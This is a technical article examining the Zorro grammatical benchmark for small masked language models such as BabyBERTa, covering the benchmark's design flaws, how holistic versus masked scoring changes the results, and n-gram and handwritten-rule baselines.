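| Phenomenon (paradigms) | Grammatical | Ungrammatical | Why the second is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun agreement (2) | this color must be commercial | this colors must be commercial | "this" needs a singular noun |
| Subject–verb agreement (4) | where does the bird go? | where does the birds go? | "does" needs a singular subject |
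| Anaphor agreement (1) | she will give herself the wire | she will give himself the wire | the reflexive must match "she" |
| Argument structure (3) | will robert eat? | will robert force? | "force" needs an object |
| Binding (1) | sarah thinks about herself making a tree | … makes a tree | "herself" can't be the subject of "makes" |
| Case (1) | they gave the person the tour | the person gave they the tour | "they" can only be a subject |
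| Ellipsis (1) | allen got one roman brain and chris got two | … one brain and chris got two roman | the adjective can't stay behind when the noun is dropped |
| Filler-gap (2) | chris reached the bear that is washing trains | … who the bear is washing trains | nothing is missing for "who" to stand for |
| Irregular forms (1) | sarah spoke without thinking last night | sarah spoken without thinking last night | "spoken" needs "has" or "had" |
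| Island effects (2) | what did sarah and the person work for? | … sarah work for and the person? | a question can't reach into one half of a phrase joined by "and" |
| Local attractor (1) | can the husband change? | can the husband changes? | "can" needs the bare verb |
| Negative polarity items (2) | would william ever keep the movie? | william would ever keep the movie? | "ever" needs a question, a negation or a word like "only" |
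| Quantifiers (2) | there was a leg that anne made | … most leg that anne made | "there was" can't introduce "most" |

Eleven of the 13 phenomena come from BLiMP, and Huebner and colleagues added the other two. The first, case, tests whether a model distinguishes the subject and object forms of pronouns such as "they". Huebner and colleagues describe case as two paradigms but list only one, and their total of 23 paradigms is correct only if case counts as one. The second, local attractor, uses the "can the husband changes?" pair to detect models that rely on adjacent words when scoring a sentence.

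The test leaves out one BLiMP phenomenon, control and raising, because the small vocabulary had too few suitable words. BLiMP tests it with pairs like "there was bound to be a fish escaping" and "there was unable to be a fish escaping". "Bound" can take an empty subject such as "there", while "unable" needs a subject that could have an ability. The omission probably raised BabyBERTa's average, since the model scored only 54.8% on these paradigms in BLiMP. But it may be reasonable in a test for young children, because Vázquez Martínez and colleagues list control among the structures that English-speaking children learn rather late.

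Neither test includes the best-known mistakes of small children, such as "breaked". Warstadt and colleagues avoided these forms because some models' vocabularies lack them. Zorro uses only whole words from BabyBERTa's vocabulary, which has much the same effect. Both tests instead contrast two real forms, such as "spoke" and "spoken".

### Sentences that make no sense

Many of Zorro's grammatical sentences are absurd. A model has to prefer "they built the mouse that farm" to "the mouse built that farm they". Huebner and colleagues chose not to match verbs with suitable subjects and objects, because a model might otherwise use the meaning of a sentence to find the right answer. BLiMP also has odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but they are unintentional.

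*What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) illustrates the worry with a sentence that begins "the dogs playing in the neighborhood park" and continues with "bark" or "barks". Because dogs bark and parks don't, a model can pick the plural verb without working out which noun is the subject.

To remove such clues, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, replaced the content words of real sentences with random words of the same part of speech and grammatical form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "it stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". Their networks had to choose the verb form that agrees. In English, accuracy fell from 81.0% on the original sentences to 74.1% on the nonsense. Some of the original score therefore came from meaning or familiar word combinations,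 but most of it did not depend on them.

Nonsense also makes the task harder for people. Gulordava and colleagues gave the Italian version of their test to native speakers, whose accuracy fell from 94.5% on ordinary sentences to 88.4% on nonsense ones. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues object to both benchmarks on these grounds. They quote "the lie on the foot is flat" from Zorro and ask how one can know that the absurdity doesn't interfere with the test of grammar. Warstadt and colleagues had already argued that both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so any difference in their scores must come from the grammar.

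As evidence, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues cite *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously* (Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues, 2018), in which people compared all 120 possible orders of the words in Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Three orders ranked above the original, including "green colorless ideas sleep furiously". This is weak support because all three are arguably grammatical and the experiment included no sensible sentences for comparison.

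Lasri, Seminck and colleagues (2022) test this more directly in *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences*. They collected judgements from 270 people on subject-verb agreement in nine types of English sentence, with meaningful and meaningless versions of each, and ran BERT on the same types. Both people and BERT made more mistakes on the meaningless sentences, especially when a noun that differed in number from the subject came between the subject and the verb. The effect was stronger for BERT. For the simplest sentences, such as "the author laughs", people did not do significantly worse on the meaningless versions.

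So the damage depends on the sentence's structure, and a low score on a Zorro paradigm could reflect the grammar, the nonsense or both. The defence that both sentences are equally implausible is also weaker for Zorro than for BLiMP, because some Zorro pairs rearrange several words. Robert faces a kiss in "what did robert eat while facing the kiss?" but eats it in the ungrammatical version, "what did robert eat the kiss while facing?" A model could reject the second sentence because "kiss" is an unlikely object of "eat", whatever the syntax, and the nonsense was supposed to remove that sort of clue.

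### Limits of the design

To build Zorro, Huebner and colleagues removed the BLiMP paradigms that would not fit the small vocabulary and those on which earlier models had scored poorly, then picked at random from the rest. They acknowledge that this selection makes it easier to score high on Zorro than on BLiMP.

The selection can hide failures as well as raise the average. In one BLiMP paradigm, "Brett knew what many waiters find" is grammatical but "Brett knew that many waiters find" is not, because "find" lacks an object. In the reverse paradigm, nothing is missing and "that" is correct. When Vázquez Martínez and colleagues tested BabyBERTa on both, it scored 90.9% where "that" was correct and 29.1% where the question word was. A model that mostly prefers "that", regardless of what follows, would show this pattern. Zorro doesn't include both paradigms. In its published examples of filler-gap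 pairs, the question word appears only in the ungrammatical sentence, so the same preference would earn a high score.

Zorro's templates are also less varied than BLiMP's. A BLiMP template may call for any verb phrase, and the script builds whatever objects or clauses the chosen verb needs. The 2,000 pairs in a Zorro paradigm are more like a few questions repeated with different words. Varying the words reduces the influence of any single one, but the pairs can't show whether a model would recognise the same rule in a differently built sentence. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues found that simple rules about word position solve most of the paradigms.

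Huebner and colleagues collected no human judgements for Zorro. Because its templates are similar to BLiMP's, they expect that people would agree with the intended answers about as often as they do on BLiMP, where the majority verdict matched in 96.4% of cases. This is optimistic, because Warstadt and colleagues had to discard two BLiMP paradigms after their human check, even though their sentences were more sensible than Zorro's. Without a human score, we cannot tell how close a model's 80% on Zorro is to human performance.

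Padovani and colleagues criticise the restriction to whole words. They argue that a model with a solid grasp of syntax should cope when the tokenizer splits an important word into pieces. Zorro never tests this for BabyBERTa. The restriction also ties the test to one model's vocabulary. This did little harm to RoBERTa-base, whose vocabulary lacks only 24 of the 571 content words, but a model trained on a different corpus may split many more.

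Some later users have filtered the test further. In *Baby Scale*, Feng and colleagues kept only pairs in which every token occurs in their own training data. *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM* (2026) reports removing words that are absent from the training text and words that its tokenizer splits. This is fair to the models within each project, but two published Zorro scores may refer to different sets of sentences. The scores are also averaged differently, over the 23 paradigms by Huebner and colleagues and over the 13 phenomena in *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM*. This matters little for BabyBERTa, since the paradigm scores that Vázquez Martínez and colleagues list for it average 78.9% by the first method and 78.3% by the second.

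Several 2026 papers combine Zorro with other measures. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap in Sensitivity* (2026) draws its test items from Zorro and BLiMP. *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (2026) also measures how grammatical a model's own sentences are, which minimal-pair tests can't measure. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) breaks the Zorro results down by phenomenon, which is sensible because the paradigms cover English grammar unevenly.

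### The revised version

Huebner and colleagues revised Zorro after running the experiments in their paper. The current version capitalises names, pairs the content words differently and leaves out ambiguous words such as "Spanish", which can be a noun or an adjective. The page for the released models lists new scores as of October 2021.

| Model | Original version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
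| RoBERTa-base | 81.0 | 82.6 |
| BabyBERTa (best model) | 80.5 | 80.3 |

RoBERTa-base gained because it had learned names mostly with capital letters, and the original test used lowercase names such as "sarah" and "robert". BabyBERTa ignores capitals, and its small loss comes from removing the ambiguous words. The changes are minor, but they widen the gap between the two models from half a point to 2.3 points. Anyone who wants to reproduce the published figures needs the version marked "CoNLL2021" in the repository.

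### A checklist for other languages

Much of what went wrong or remained uncertain in Zorro is avoidable. Someone writing a similar test in another language could proceed as follows.

1. **Start from the grammar of the language.** A translation of the English test will miss what matters. CLiMP, a Chinese test, uses a translation of BLiMP's vocabulary with some Chinese additions. According to *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024), it covers only nine phenomena because Mandarin has less inflection.
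2. **Choose words that occur in every training corpus.** Check this before the tokenizer splits anything. Include some words that the tokenizer does split, and report their scores separately.
3. **Remove ambiguous forms.** Gulordava and colleagues dropped any form that appeared as a different part of speech more than 10% of the time. This matters most in languages like English, where a plural noun and a singular verb often look the same.
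4. **Balance frequency word by word.** Matching the totals of whole lists is not enough. Padovani and colleagues sorted nouns and verbs into ten frequency bands and drew from each. Compare the two forms within a pair as well, such as the singular and the plural.
5. **Write several different templates for each rule, and a mirror image where the grammar allows one.** A model that simply prefers one word should end up at 50%.
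6. **Keep the two sentences equally long and change as little as possible.** *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM* notes that Zorro scores can shift with corrections for sentence length, because some pairs are unequal. The shift was small for trained models and larger for untrained ones.
7. **Fill each template with both sensible and nonsensical words.** The difference between the two scores shows how much a model relies on meaning.
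8. **Test people before testing models.** For BLiMP, 20 native speakers judged five pairs from each paradigm, and a paradigm stayed in only if the majority chose the intended sentence in at least four. A test meant for comparison with children also needs children's answers.
9. **Match the test to the model's input.** For models that learn from sound, Lavechin, Sy and colleagues (2023), in *BabySLM*, offer a test with simple pairs such as "the prince needs the princess" and "the prince need the princess".
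10. **Publish the exact sentences with a version number.** If a later user filters them, the score should come with a list of the pairs that remain.

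## Scoring the sentences, and how the method changes the result

A masked language model gives no probability for a whole sentence, so anyone who tests one on Zorro must decide how to turn its predictions for single tokens into a sentence score. Huebner and colleagues used holistic scoring for their main result and masked scoring as a check. The two methods give almost identical results for BabyBERTa, but their results differ by 8 to 14 points for the RoBERTa-base models it is compared with.

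### Two ways to score a sentence

In holistic scoring, the model receives the complete sentence with nothing hidden, and the score adds up its errors on the tokens that are really there:

holistic error(S) = − Σ log P(wᵢ | S), summed over all positions i.

The lower error wins. The input S includes wᵢ itself, so the model is predicting a word that it can see.

The method comes from Zaczynska, Feldhus and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating German Transformer Language Models with Syntactic Agreement Tests*. Earlier work on English had hidden the one word that differs between the two sentences in a pair and compared the model's probabilities for the two candidates. This failed when the tokenizer split a candidate into pieces, as it might with the German verb "lachen" (laugh), giving "lach" and "en", so those pairs had to be discarded. Scoring whole sentences saved most of them, although Zaczynska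 and colleagues still discarded pairs whose sentences had different numbers of tokens. They knew that without masking the model can see the word it is predicting, but argued that this does no harm when comparing two whole sentences. The larger of their two models scored above 90% on nine of 14 tests, so the method is usable even with the words visible. They did not run masked scoring on the same sentences, which would have shown how much accuracy is lost by leaving the words visible.

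Masked scoring hides one token at a time. For a sentence of eight tokens, the model receives eight copies, each with a different token hidden, and the score adds up the log-probabilities of the hidden tokens:

masked score(S) = Σ log P(wᵢ | S with wᵢ hidden), summed over all positions i.

The model is taken to prefer the sentence with the higher score. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, call this score a pseudo-log-likelihood, because it differs from the log-probability of the sentence. Their example is "San Francisco". GPT-2, a causal model, gives it −8.7, of which −7.7 is for "San", which is hard to guess without context. A large RoBERTa gives it −1.0, because "Francisco" makes "San" almost certain. The masked score thus measures how well the words fit together and depends little on how often people would say them, which may suit a grammar test. On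 BLiMP, RoBERTa beat GPT-2 by around ten points on filler-gap dependencies, island effects and negative polarity items.

Salazar and colleagues also tried scoring whole sentences without masks, on a task where BERT helps choose among candidate transcriptions of recorded speech. The share of wrong words was 7.2% without BERT, 4.4% with masked scoring and 5.8% with unmasked scoring. They found it remarkable that unmasked scoring helped at all, and suggested that it works because 20% of BERT's training targets are not masked.

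### How visible targets distort the holistic score

BabyBERTa's training never leaves a target word unchanged and visible, because such targets teach the model to copy. This choice affects one scoring method but not the other, masked scoring. Suppose an ideal learner outputs exactly the probabilities its training implies, and let p be the probability of a word given only the rest of the sentence. In masked scoring, the word contributes log p whether or not training included unchanged, visible targets.

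In holistic scoring the training makes a difference. Under standard practice, a visible target is the original word half the time and a random draw from the V tokens of the vocabulary the other half. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the visible word is the original is then approximately

p / (p + 1/V).

Suppose training leaves target words unchanged as often as it replaces them with random ones. With BabyBERTa's vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, a word whose probability p is 0.1 when masked should then get about 0.999 when visible, and a word with p = 0.01 should get 0.988. Masked scoring separates these two words by 2.3 points of log-probability, while holistic scoring separates them by 0.01. Under holistic scoring, only words with p near or below one in 8,000 produce large errors. In BabyBERTa's training, however, every visible target is random and carries no information about the original,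 so the ideal output is p. The two methods then give the same number with opposite signs.

This table compares the Zorro pair "the brother by the lion is red" and "the brothers by the lion is red". The probabilities are invented, and the errors follow from the formulas above. The remaining tokens have equal values in both sentences, so they cancel out.

| Token | Invented p | Masked score | Holistic error, trained with visible targets | Holistic error, trained without them |
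|---|---|---|---|---|
| brother | 0.002 | −6.2 | 0.06 | 6.2 |
| lion | 0.00005 | −9.9 | 1.24 | 9.9 |
| is | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.5 |
| **Grammatical total** | | **−16.6** | **1.30** | **16.6** |
| brothers | 0.0004 | −7.8 | 0.27 | 7.8 |
| lion | 0.0001 | −9.2 | 0.80 | 9.2 |
| is | 0.1 | −2.3 | 0.00 | 2.3 |
| **Ungrammatical total** | | **−19.3** | **1.07** | **19.3** |

The grammatical sentence gets the better score under masked scoring. Holistic scoring gives the same result for a model trained without visible targets, but the opposite result for a model trained with them. In that last case, the clash between "brothers" and "is" barely affects the scores, because "is" is likely enough in both sentences to produce almost no error. The result depends instead on "lion", which is improbable in both sentences but slightly less so after "brothers".

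Real networks only approximate this ideal. But Zorro's sentences are deliberately nonsensical, so they are full of improbable words. This probably makes the test especially hard for models that combine standard training with holistic scoring.

### What masked scoring does to the BabyBERTa result

Huebner and colleagues scored their models on Zorro both ways, with these averages (the fully trained RoBERTa-base is a single model):

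| Model | Training text | Visible targets | Holistic | Masked | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyBERTa | AO-CHILDES | no | 77.9 | 78.0 | 0.1 |
| BabyBERTa | AO-CHILDES | yes | 60.5 | 77.6 | 17.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | AO-CHILDES | yes | 59.9 | 72.4 | 12.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 10 million words | yes | 64.4 | 78.1 | 13.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 30 billion words | yes | 82.5 | 90.2 | 7.7 |

Masked scoring considerably improves the results of every model trained with visible targets but barely improves BabyBERTa's, much as the calculation predicts. Huebner and colleagues describe unmasking as a handicap because it leaves models dependent on masks during the test, while BabyBERTa does equally well with or without them.

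Whether BabyBERTa nearly matches RoBERTa-base therefore depends on the scoring method. The gap between their average scores is 4.6 points under holistic scoring and 12.2 under masked scoring, where BabyBERTa gets 22% of the pairs wrong and RoBERTa-base about 10%. Huebner and colleagues used holistic scoring for all models to keep the comparison fair, but using the same method can still be unfair when it penalises a training practice that only some of the models share.

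Two other conclusions change under masked scoring. Removing the visible targets improved BabyBERTa by 17.4 points under holistic scoring but by only 0.4 under masked scoring. The version with visible targets had evidently learned about as much of the grammar in Zorro, but holistic scoring did not detect it. Huebner and colleagues also concluded from the holistic scores that RoBERTa-base does poorly on small amounts of text. Under masked scoring, the RoBERTa-base trained on 10 million words matches BabyBERTa, though BabyBERTa was trained on about half as much text.

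When both models train on AO-CHILDES with visible targets, BabyBERTa still leads RoBERTa-base by 5.2 points under masked scoring, compared with 0.6 under holistic scoring. BabyBERTa's smaller network and single-sentence inputs may explain this lead, but so may its more extensive tuning or different training software.

The scoring method also affects how much BabyBERTa appears to vary between runs. The three released models had holistic scores of 80.3, 78.6 and 74.5 on the revised Zorro. Huebner and colleagues list masked scores of 79.9, 78.2 and 78.1 for the same models. The third model looks clearly worse than the others under holistic scoring, but about as good as the second under masked scoring. Three models are too few to be sure, but some of the apparent variation in grammar may come from how well each run suits holistic scoring.

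### BabyBERTa on BLiMP

For BLiMP, Huebner and colleagues used masked scoring so they could compare their results with those of Salazar and colleagues. Each BabyBERTa figure below comes from one model picked at random from ten.

| Model | Training text | BLiMP overall | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyBERTa | AO-CHILDES | 61.6 | 56.0 |
| BabyBERTa, 50,000-token vocabulary | AO-CHILDES | 63.2 | 56.2 |
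| BabyBERTa | simplified news | 64.4 | 73.3 |
| BabyBERTa | Wikipedia | 64.6 | 68.5 |
| BabyBERTa | all three corpora | 69.1 | 83.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | AO-CHILDES | 62.1 | 57.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 10 million words | 74.1 | 77.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 30 billion words | 85.4 | 91.9 |

According to Huebner and colleagues, BabyBERTa scores much lower on BLiMP than on Zorro because BLiMP contains unfamiliar words and Zorro reuses paradigms that were easy for earlier models.

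The figures only partly support the point about unfamiliar words. A longer token list raises the score by 1.6 points, which could be chance, and it can't teach a model words that are missing from the text. Changing the training text helps more with subject–verb agreement. BabyBERTa is near chance on it after training on AO-CHILDES but reaches 83.5% with all three corpora, so the network can learn it. Still, BabyBERTa trained on Wikipedia scores nearly ten points below the RoBERTa-base trained on 10 million words of Wikipedia and books. Both learned from text written for adults, so missing words probably don't explain most of that gap. The amount of training is a likelier explanation, since Çağatan got a network of BabyBERTa's size to 74.1% on BLiMP with more mask patterns and more passes over a mixed corpus.

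Easier paradigms can't account for the whole difference either, if they helped all models equally. The RoBERTa-base models trained on adult text have scores only four or five points apart on the two tests, little more than a quarter of BabyBERTa's 16.4-point drop. But the easier paradigms may have helped BabyBERTa more. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues show that Zorro's templates are far less complex than BLiMP's, and complex sentences could well be harder for a model whose training sentences averaged six words.

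Huebner and colleagues were also puzzled that BabyBERTa did not beat RoBERTa-base on BLiMP, and they attribute this to masked scoring, which removes RoBERTa's handicap. That explains the fully trained RoBERTa-base's large lead, but not the result for the two models trained on AO-CHILDES. Of these two, BabyBERTa leads by 5.6 points on Zorro under masked scoring but trails by half a point on BLiMP, so something about the test must matter as well.

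### Which method is closer to human judgement

Despite these results, Huebner and colleagues argue for holistic scoring because it resembles how people judge whether a sentence is acceptable. People read the whole sentence, rather than rereading it with a different word covered each time. Huebner and colleagues recommend that future work train models to do well under holistic scoring. They also prefer scoring a complete sentence to measuring how unexpected one chosen word is given only the words to its left.

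Like a human reader, the model receives the complete sentence, but it then has to guess words that are already in its input, which readers have no need to do. Listeners hear a sentence one word at a time, which is why Padovani and colleagues consider causal models closer to human language processing. The resemblance to readers is a good reason to train models that can handle complete sentences, but a weaker reason to rank models by a method that some of them were never trained for.

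Holistic scoring is also faster, because it takes only one pass through the network per sentence. Salazar and colleagues tried to get the same speed by training BERT to predict its own masked score from the complete sentence. On their speech task, this method had an error rate of 4.6% of words, close to the 4.4% for real masked scoring.

### Words split into several tokens

Masked scoring has its own flaw, which Kauf and Ivanova (2023) describe in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*. BERT's tokenizer splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir". Masked scoring hides only one piece at a time, so the model can easily guess each piece from the other two. A rare word can therefore get a very high score even in a sentence where nobody would expect it.

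Their correction hides the later pieces of the same word along with the target:

corrected score(S) = Σ log P(piece t of word w | S with pieces t, t+1, … of w hidden), summed over all pieces of all words.

To score "souvenir", the corrected method first hides all three pieces and predicts "so", then reveals "so" and predicts "uven", and finally reveals "uven" and predicts "ir". Kauf and Ivanova also tried hiding all the word's pieces for every prediction, but this penalised rare words too heavily. They checked the methods against simple expectations, such as longer sentences getting lower scores on average. In a set of short sentences where BERT's tokenizer split about a fifth of the words, the original method gave longer sentences higher scores on average, but the corrected one did not.

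The choice affects BLiMP even though its pairs are tightly controlled:

| Model | Original masking | Corrected masking | Whole word hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.2 | 84.7 | 83.1 |
| BERT-large | 84.8 | 85.0 | 82.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 85.4 | 86.7 | 85.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 86.5 | 87.5 | 85.9 |

The correction does not change BabyBERTa's score on Zorro, because every word in the test is a single token in its vocabulary. On BLiMP, the correction might affect BabyBERTa more than the models in the table, because its vocabulary of 8,192 tokens splits more words, but the published BLiMP score of 61.6% uses the original method.

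Only some researchers have adopted the correction. Padovani and colleagues used it in 2025, but *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (2026) calls pseudo-log-likelihood the natural scoring rule for a masked model and cites the version by Salazar and colleagues. The paper tests whether a model scores real words higher than invented ones. Tokenizers often split invented words, so the masking method could affect the results considerably.

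Padovani and colleagues also ran two of the released BabyBERTa models through their own evaluation. The model trained without visible targets scored 66% on Zorro and the one trained with them scored 68%, about 10 to 12 points below the published masked scores. They do not explain the difference. It may be due to a mismatch in text preparation, since BabyBERTa does not work properly with the tokenizer's default settings, according to the page for the released models. The two models again scored close together, which fits the finding that visible targets matter little under masked scoring.

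### Causal models and critical words

Causal models avoid most of these problems because their token probabilities multiply to a true sentence probability, usually computed by adding logarithms. GPT-2's tokenizer attaches each space to the word that follows, so the probability that a word has ended counts towards the next word's score. Padovani and colleagues correct for this by moving that probability back to the word that ended. These shifts largely cancel out over a whole sentence, but they matter when scoring a single word.

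For their own agreement test, Padovani and colleagues do score a single word. They keep the verb the same and change the subject, as in "the farmer next to the guards arrives" and "the farmers next to the guards arrives". The result depends on

log P(arrives | the farmer next to the guards) − log P(arrives | the farmers next to the guards),

and the model passes if the difference is positive. Since the same verb appears on both sides, it doesn't matter how the tokenizer splits it, and a generally common verb gets no advantage over a rare one. The method needs a critical word that comes after everything relevant to it. Many Zorro pairs have none, such as "they built the mouse that farm" and its scrambled counterpart.

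Zorro was designed for masked models, so Feng and colleagues had to adapt it for GPT-2 in their 2024 study. They converted the pairs to BLiMP's format and ran them through the BabyLM Challenge's software. Because their training transcripts labelled each speaker, they also put a speaker label before every test sentence. For models trained on CHILDES, they used the mother's label because it had worked best in preliminary tests, a choice that may raise the scores slightly. They kept all of Zorro's sentences and warn against comparing their scores with those of researchers who removed pairs containing unfamiliar words.

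Some newer models can be scored by either causal or masked prediction. GPT-BERT, which Feng and colleagues use in *Baby Scale*, is a single network trained on both, so anyone reporting its score should say which kind the test used.

### What to publish with a score

A score such as "80% on Zorro" is hard to interpret without further details, most importantly the scoring method. For a masked model, the description of the method should include how it treats split words and whether training left any targets visible. Readers need both the holistic and the masked score when these choices could change a ranking, as they do for BabyBERTa and the smaller RoBERTa-base. They also need to know whether the paired sentences differ in length, because summing and averaging over tokens can then give different results.

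Readers need to know the version of the test, any filtering, the tokenizer settings, any text placed before the sentences, the number of training runs, and whether the score is the average of those runs or the best of them. For BabyBERTa, a usable statement would be that ten models trained on AO-CHILDES without visible targets average 78.0% on the original Zorro under masked scoring, compared with 90.2% for RoBERTa-base.

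## Checking whether simple word patterns explain the score

A score near 80% on Zorro is evidence of grammar only if a much simpler method can't reach it. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues checked this in 2023 with models that count short word sequences and with handwritten one-line rules. Kam and colleagues had already found in 2008 that a model of neighbouring word pairs could match the neural networks of the time on questions made from templates.

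### Five-grams trained on the same transcripts

A five-gram model is an n-gram model that predicts each word from the four before it, using counts from the training text:

P(w₅ | w₁ w₂ w₃ w₄) = count(w₁ w₂ w₃ w₄ w₅) / count(w₁ w₂ w₃ w₄)

Most five-word sequences in a test never occur in the training text, so five-gram models usually fall back on counts of shorter sequences. They don't represent phrases or clauses, and a word more than four places back doesn't affect the prediction.

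Vázquez Martínez and colleagues trained one five-gram model on the words of AO-CHILDES and another on their parts of speech. The second model treats "the husband changes" as a determiner, a singular noun and a singular verb, so it can recognise a pattern that appeared in its training data only with other words. They consider this a fair advantage, because infants can form word categories from the contexts words appear in, and children almost never use a word as the wrong part of speech. They labelled the test sentences with a tagger trained only on AO-CHILDES. It makes mistakes on ungrammatical sentences, which may have lowered the second model's score.

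| Method | Zorro | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| BabyBERTa | 78.9 | 60.7 |
| Five-gram over words | 63.4 | 50.7 |
| Five-gram over parts of speech | 57.6 | 37.9 |
| "Oracle" combining the two five-grams | 83.4 | 68.3 |
| Hand-written rules | 94.0 | 84.4 |

BabyBERTa leads the word model by 15.5 points on Zorro and 10 on BLiMP. Yet at least one of the five-gram models beats it on 11 of Zorro's 23 paradigms and 23 of BLiMP's 67. (The separate Zorro scores that Vázquez Martínez and colleagues list for the baselines average 0.3 to 1.7 points more than the overall figures above, which changes no ranking.)

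Their text also misprints the word model's Zorro score as 78.91%, which is BabyBERTa's score. The correct figure, in their table, is 63.44%. They compare the wrong figure with the 60.5% scored on BLiMP by a five-gram model trained on 3.1 billion words of news, and conclude that Zorro is a much weaker test. With the correct figure, the difference is only three points. Their other evidence is unaffected, including the larger share of Zorro paradigms on which a five-gram wins.

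The averages hide large differences between paradigms:

| Zorro paradigm | BabyBERTa | Words | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case of pronouns | 94.7 | 99.6 | 98.0 |
| Irregular verbs ("spoke", "spoken") | 69.7 | 62.9 | 93.6 |
| "More than" against "at least" | 64.6 | 45.1 | 82.0 |
| Adjunct island | 56.2 | 66.1 | 58.8 |
| Local attractor | 96.7 | 55.7 | 95.0 |
| Determiner and noun across an adjective | 89.9 | 50.5 | 50.1 |
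| Subject and verb across a prepositional phrase | 72.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Coordinate structure | 97.1 | 43.4 | 55.6 |
| Binding | 89.4 | 45.9 | 3.6 |
| Gender of reflexives | 51.8 | 49.2 | 2.0 |

Huebner and colleagues added the local attractor paradigm ("can the husband changes?") to catch models that rely on neighbouring words. It catches the word model, but the part-of-speech model nearly matches BabyBERTa. The verb comes only three words after "can", well within a five-gram's window, and the sequence of a modal verb, a determiner, a noun and a bare verb must be very common in speech to children.

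The part-of-speech model's very low scores also have simple explanations. "Himself" and "herself" probably have the same tag, so the model gives two sentences the same score when they differ only in that word, and a tie seems to count as a failure. The binding pairs contrast "herself making" with "herself makes". Standard tags group "herself" with "she", which often precedes a verb like "makes", so the model would wrongly prefer "herself makes" almost every time. These low scores result from how the words are tagged and are little evidence of how hard the grammar is.

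### The oracle score

The oracle counts a pair as correct if at least one of the two five-gram models gets it right. Its score of 83.4% is higher than BabyBERTa's, but nobody could use it to judge new sentences, because choosing between the two models when they disagree requires already knowing the correct answer.

If two models guessed at random, their oracle score would be 75%. The results were close to this for agreement across an adjective ("this happy pieces"), where the two models scored 50.5% and 50.1% and the oracle scored 75.1%. If the models' errors were unrelated within each paradigm, the oracle would average about 84% on Zorro, which is almost exactly its actual average.

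Vázquez Martínez and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with BabyBERTa is unfair, and use the oracle to summarize how much the two models' mistakes overlap. It works for that purpose, and shows that the mistakes are mostly different. But Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also take the oracle's high score as another sign that the paradigms depend on surface properties. That doesn't follow, because two useless models could reach 75%.

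A fairer combination uses whichever five-gram model scores higher on each paradigm as a whole. Based on the models' listed scores, this combination averages 73.7%, about five points below BabyBERTa. Choosing the better model for each paradigm still requires hindsight, but not knowledge of the answer to any individual pair.

### Rules that solve the test without grammar

The second baseline involves no training. For each paradigm, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues looked for a simple rule about words and their positions that would pick out the grammatical sentence. The rules scored 93.97% on Zorro and 84.35% on BLiMP. They outscored BabyBERTa on 22 of Zorro's 23 paradigms and 61 of BLiMP's 67, and they were perfect on 14 of the Zorro paradigms.

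One of the perfect rules is for adjunct islands. In one pair, the grammatical question is "what did robert eat while facing the kiss?" and the ungrammatical one is "what did robert eat the kiss while facing?" In the first, "what" stands for the object of "eat". In the second, "eat" already has an object, so "what" would have to stand for the object of "facing". But "facing" is inside an adjunct, here an optional clause introduced by "while", and English doesn't allow a question word to stand for something inside an adjunct. To apply this constraint, a speaker has to work out where the clause begins and which verb lacks an object.

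The hand-written rule is to choose the sentence whose third-last word is "the", counting the question mark as a word. The first question ends in "the kiss ?", so its third-last word is "the". The second ends in "while facing ?", so its third-last word is "while". Because all the pairs follow this pattern, the rule is right every time. Adding "today" before both question marks would make the rule fail without changing which question is grammatical.

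Another perfect rule is to choose whichever sentence contains "more" or "fewer". It works on pairs in which "no bird could catch more than six plants" is grammatical and the same sentence with "at least" in place of "more than" is not. "At least six" doesn't combine well with a negative subject like "no bird", but "the bird could catch at least six plants" is fine. The rule doesn't take the subject into account, so it would be useless on a companion BLiMP paradigm that keeps "at least" in both sentences and changes the subject. A different rule, rejecting sentences that begin with "no", solves that paradigm.

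The rules do less well where a paradigm depends on facts about particular words. Choosing the right gender for a reflexive requires knowing, for example, that Sarah is usually a woman's name. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues' best rule for this paradigm is to always choose "himself", which scores 52.75% because the pairs are slightly unbalanced. On the agreement paradigms, rules that check for a final -s score at least 96%, failing only on "feet" and "children".

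These results show that a perfect score on adjunct islands in Zorro is possible without any notion of a clause, so such a score alone can't establish that a model has one. The results don't show that BabyBERTa uses the rules, and Vázquez Martínez and colleagues say in their slides that they make no such claim about any model.

On several paradigms, BabyBERTa can't be following these rules. For example, it gets 56% on adjunct islands and 65% on "more than", where the rules get 100%. It also couldn't have learned the rules from the test pairs, because it never trained on them. Whoever wrote the rules could see the answers and choose a different rule for each paradigm. Some of the BLiMP rules contradict each other. One chooses the sentence without a question word, and the rule for the reverse paradigm chooses the sentence with one. A learner that isn't told which paradigm a pair belongs to could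 not follow both.

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues argue that speech to children is so simple that a learner could handle most of it by matching patterns. For example, almost every "himself" in it follows "he" or a male noun, with nothing else in the sentence it could refer to, so a model could learn a rule about word order from the transcripts and pass the test with it. This is a reasonable worry, but it applies only to patterns that are common in the training text. N-gram models measure some of those patterns directly, so they are better evidence about BabyBERTa than rules written by people who knew the test answers.

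### What BabyBERTa adds to counting

On seven Zorro paradigms, neither five-gram model scores above 60%. These are agreement across a relative clause, "ever" in questions, and five of the last six paradigms in the table above (all except the local attractor in questions).

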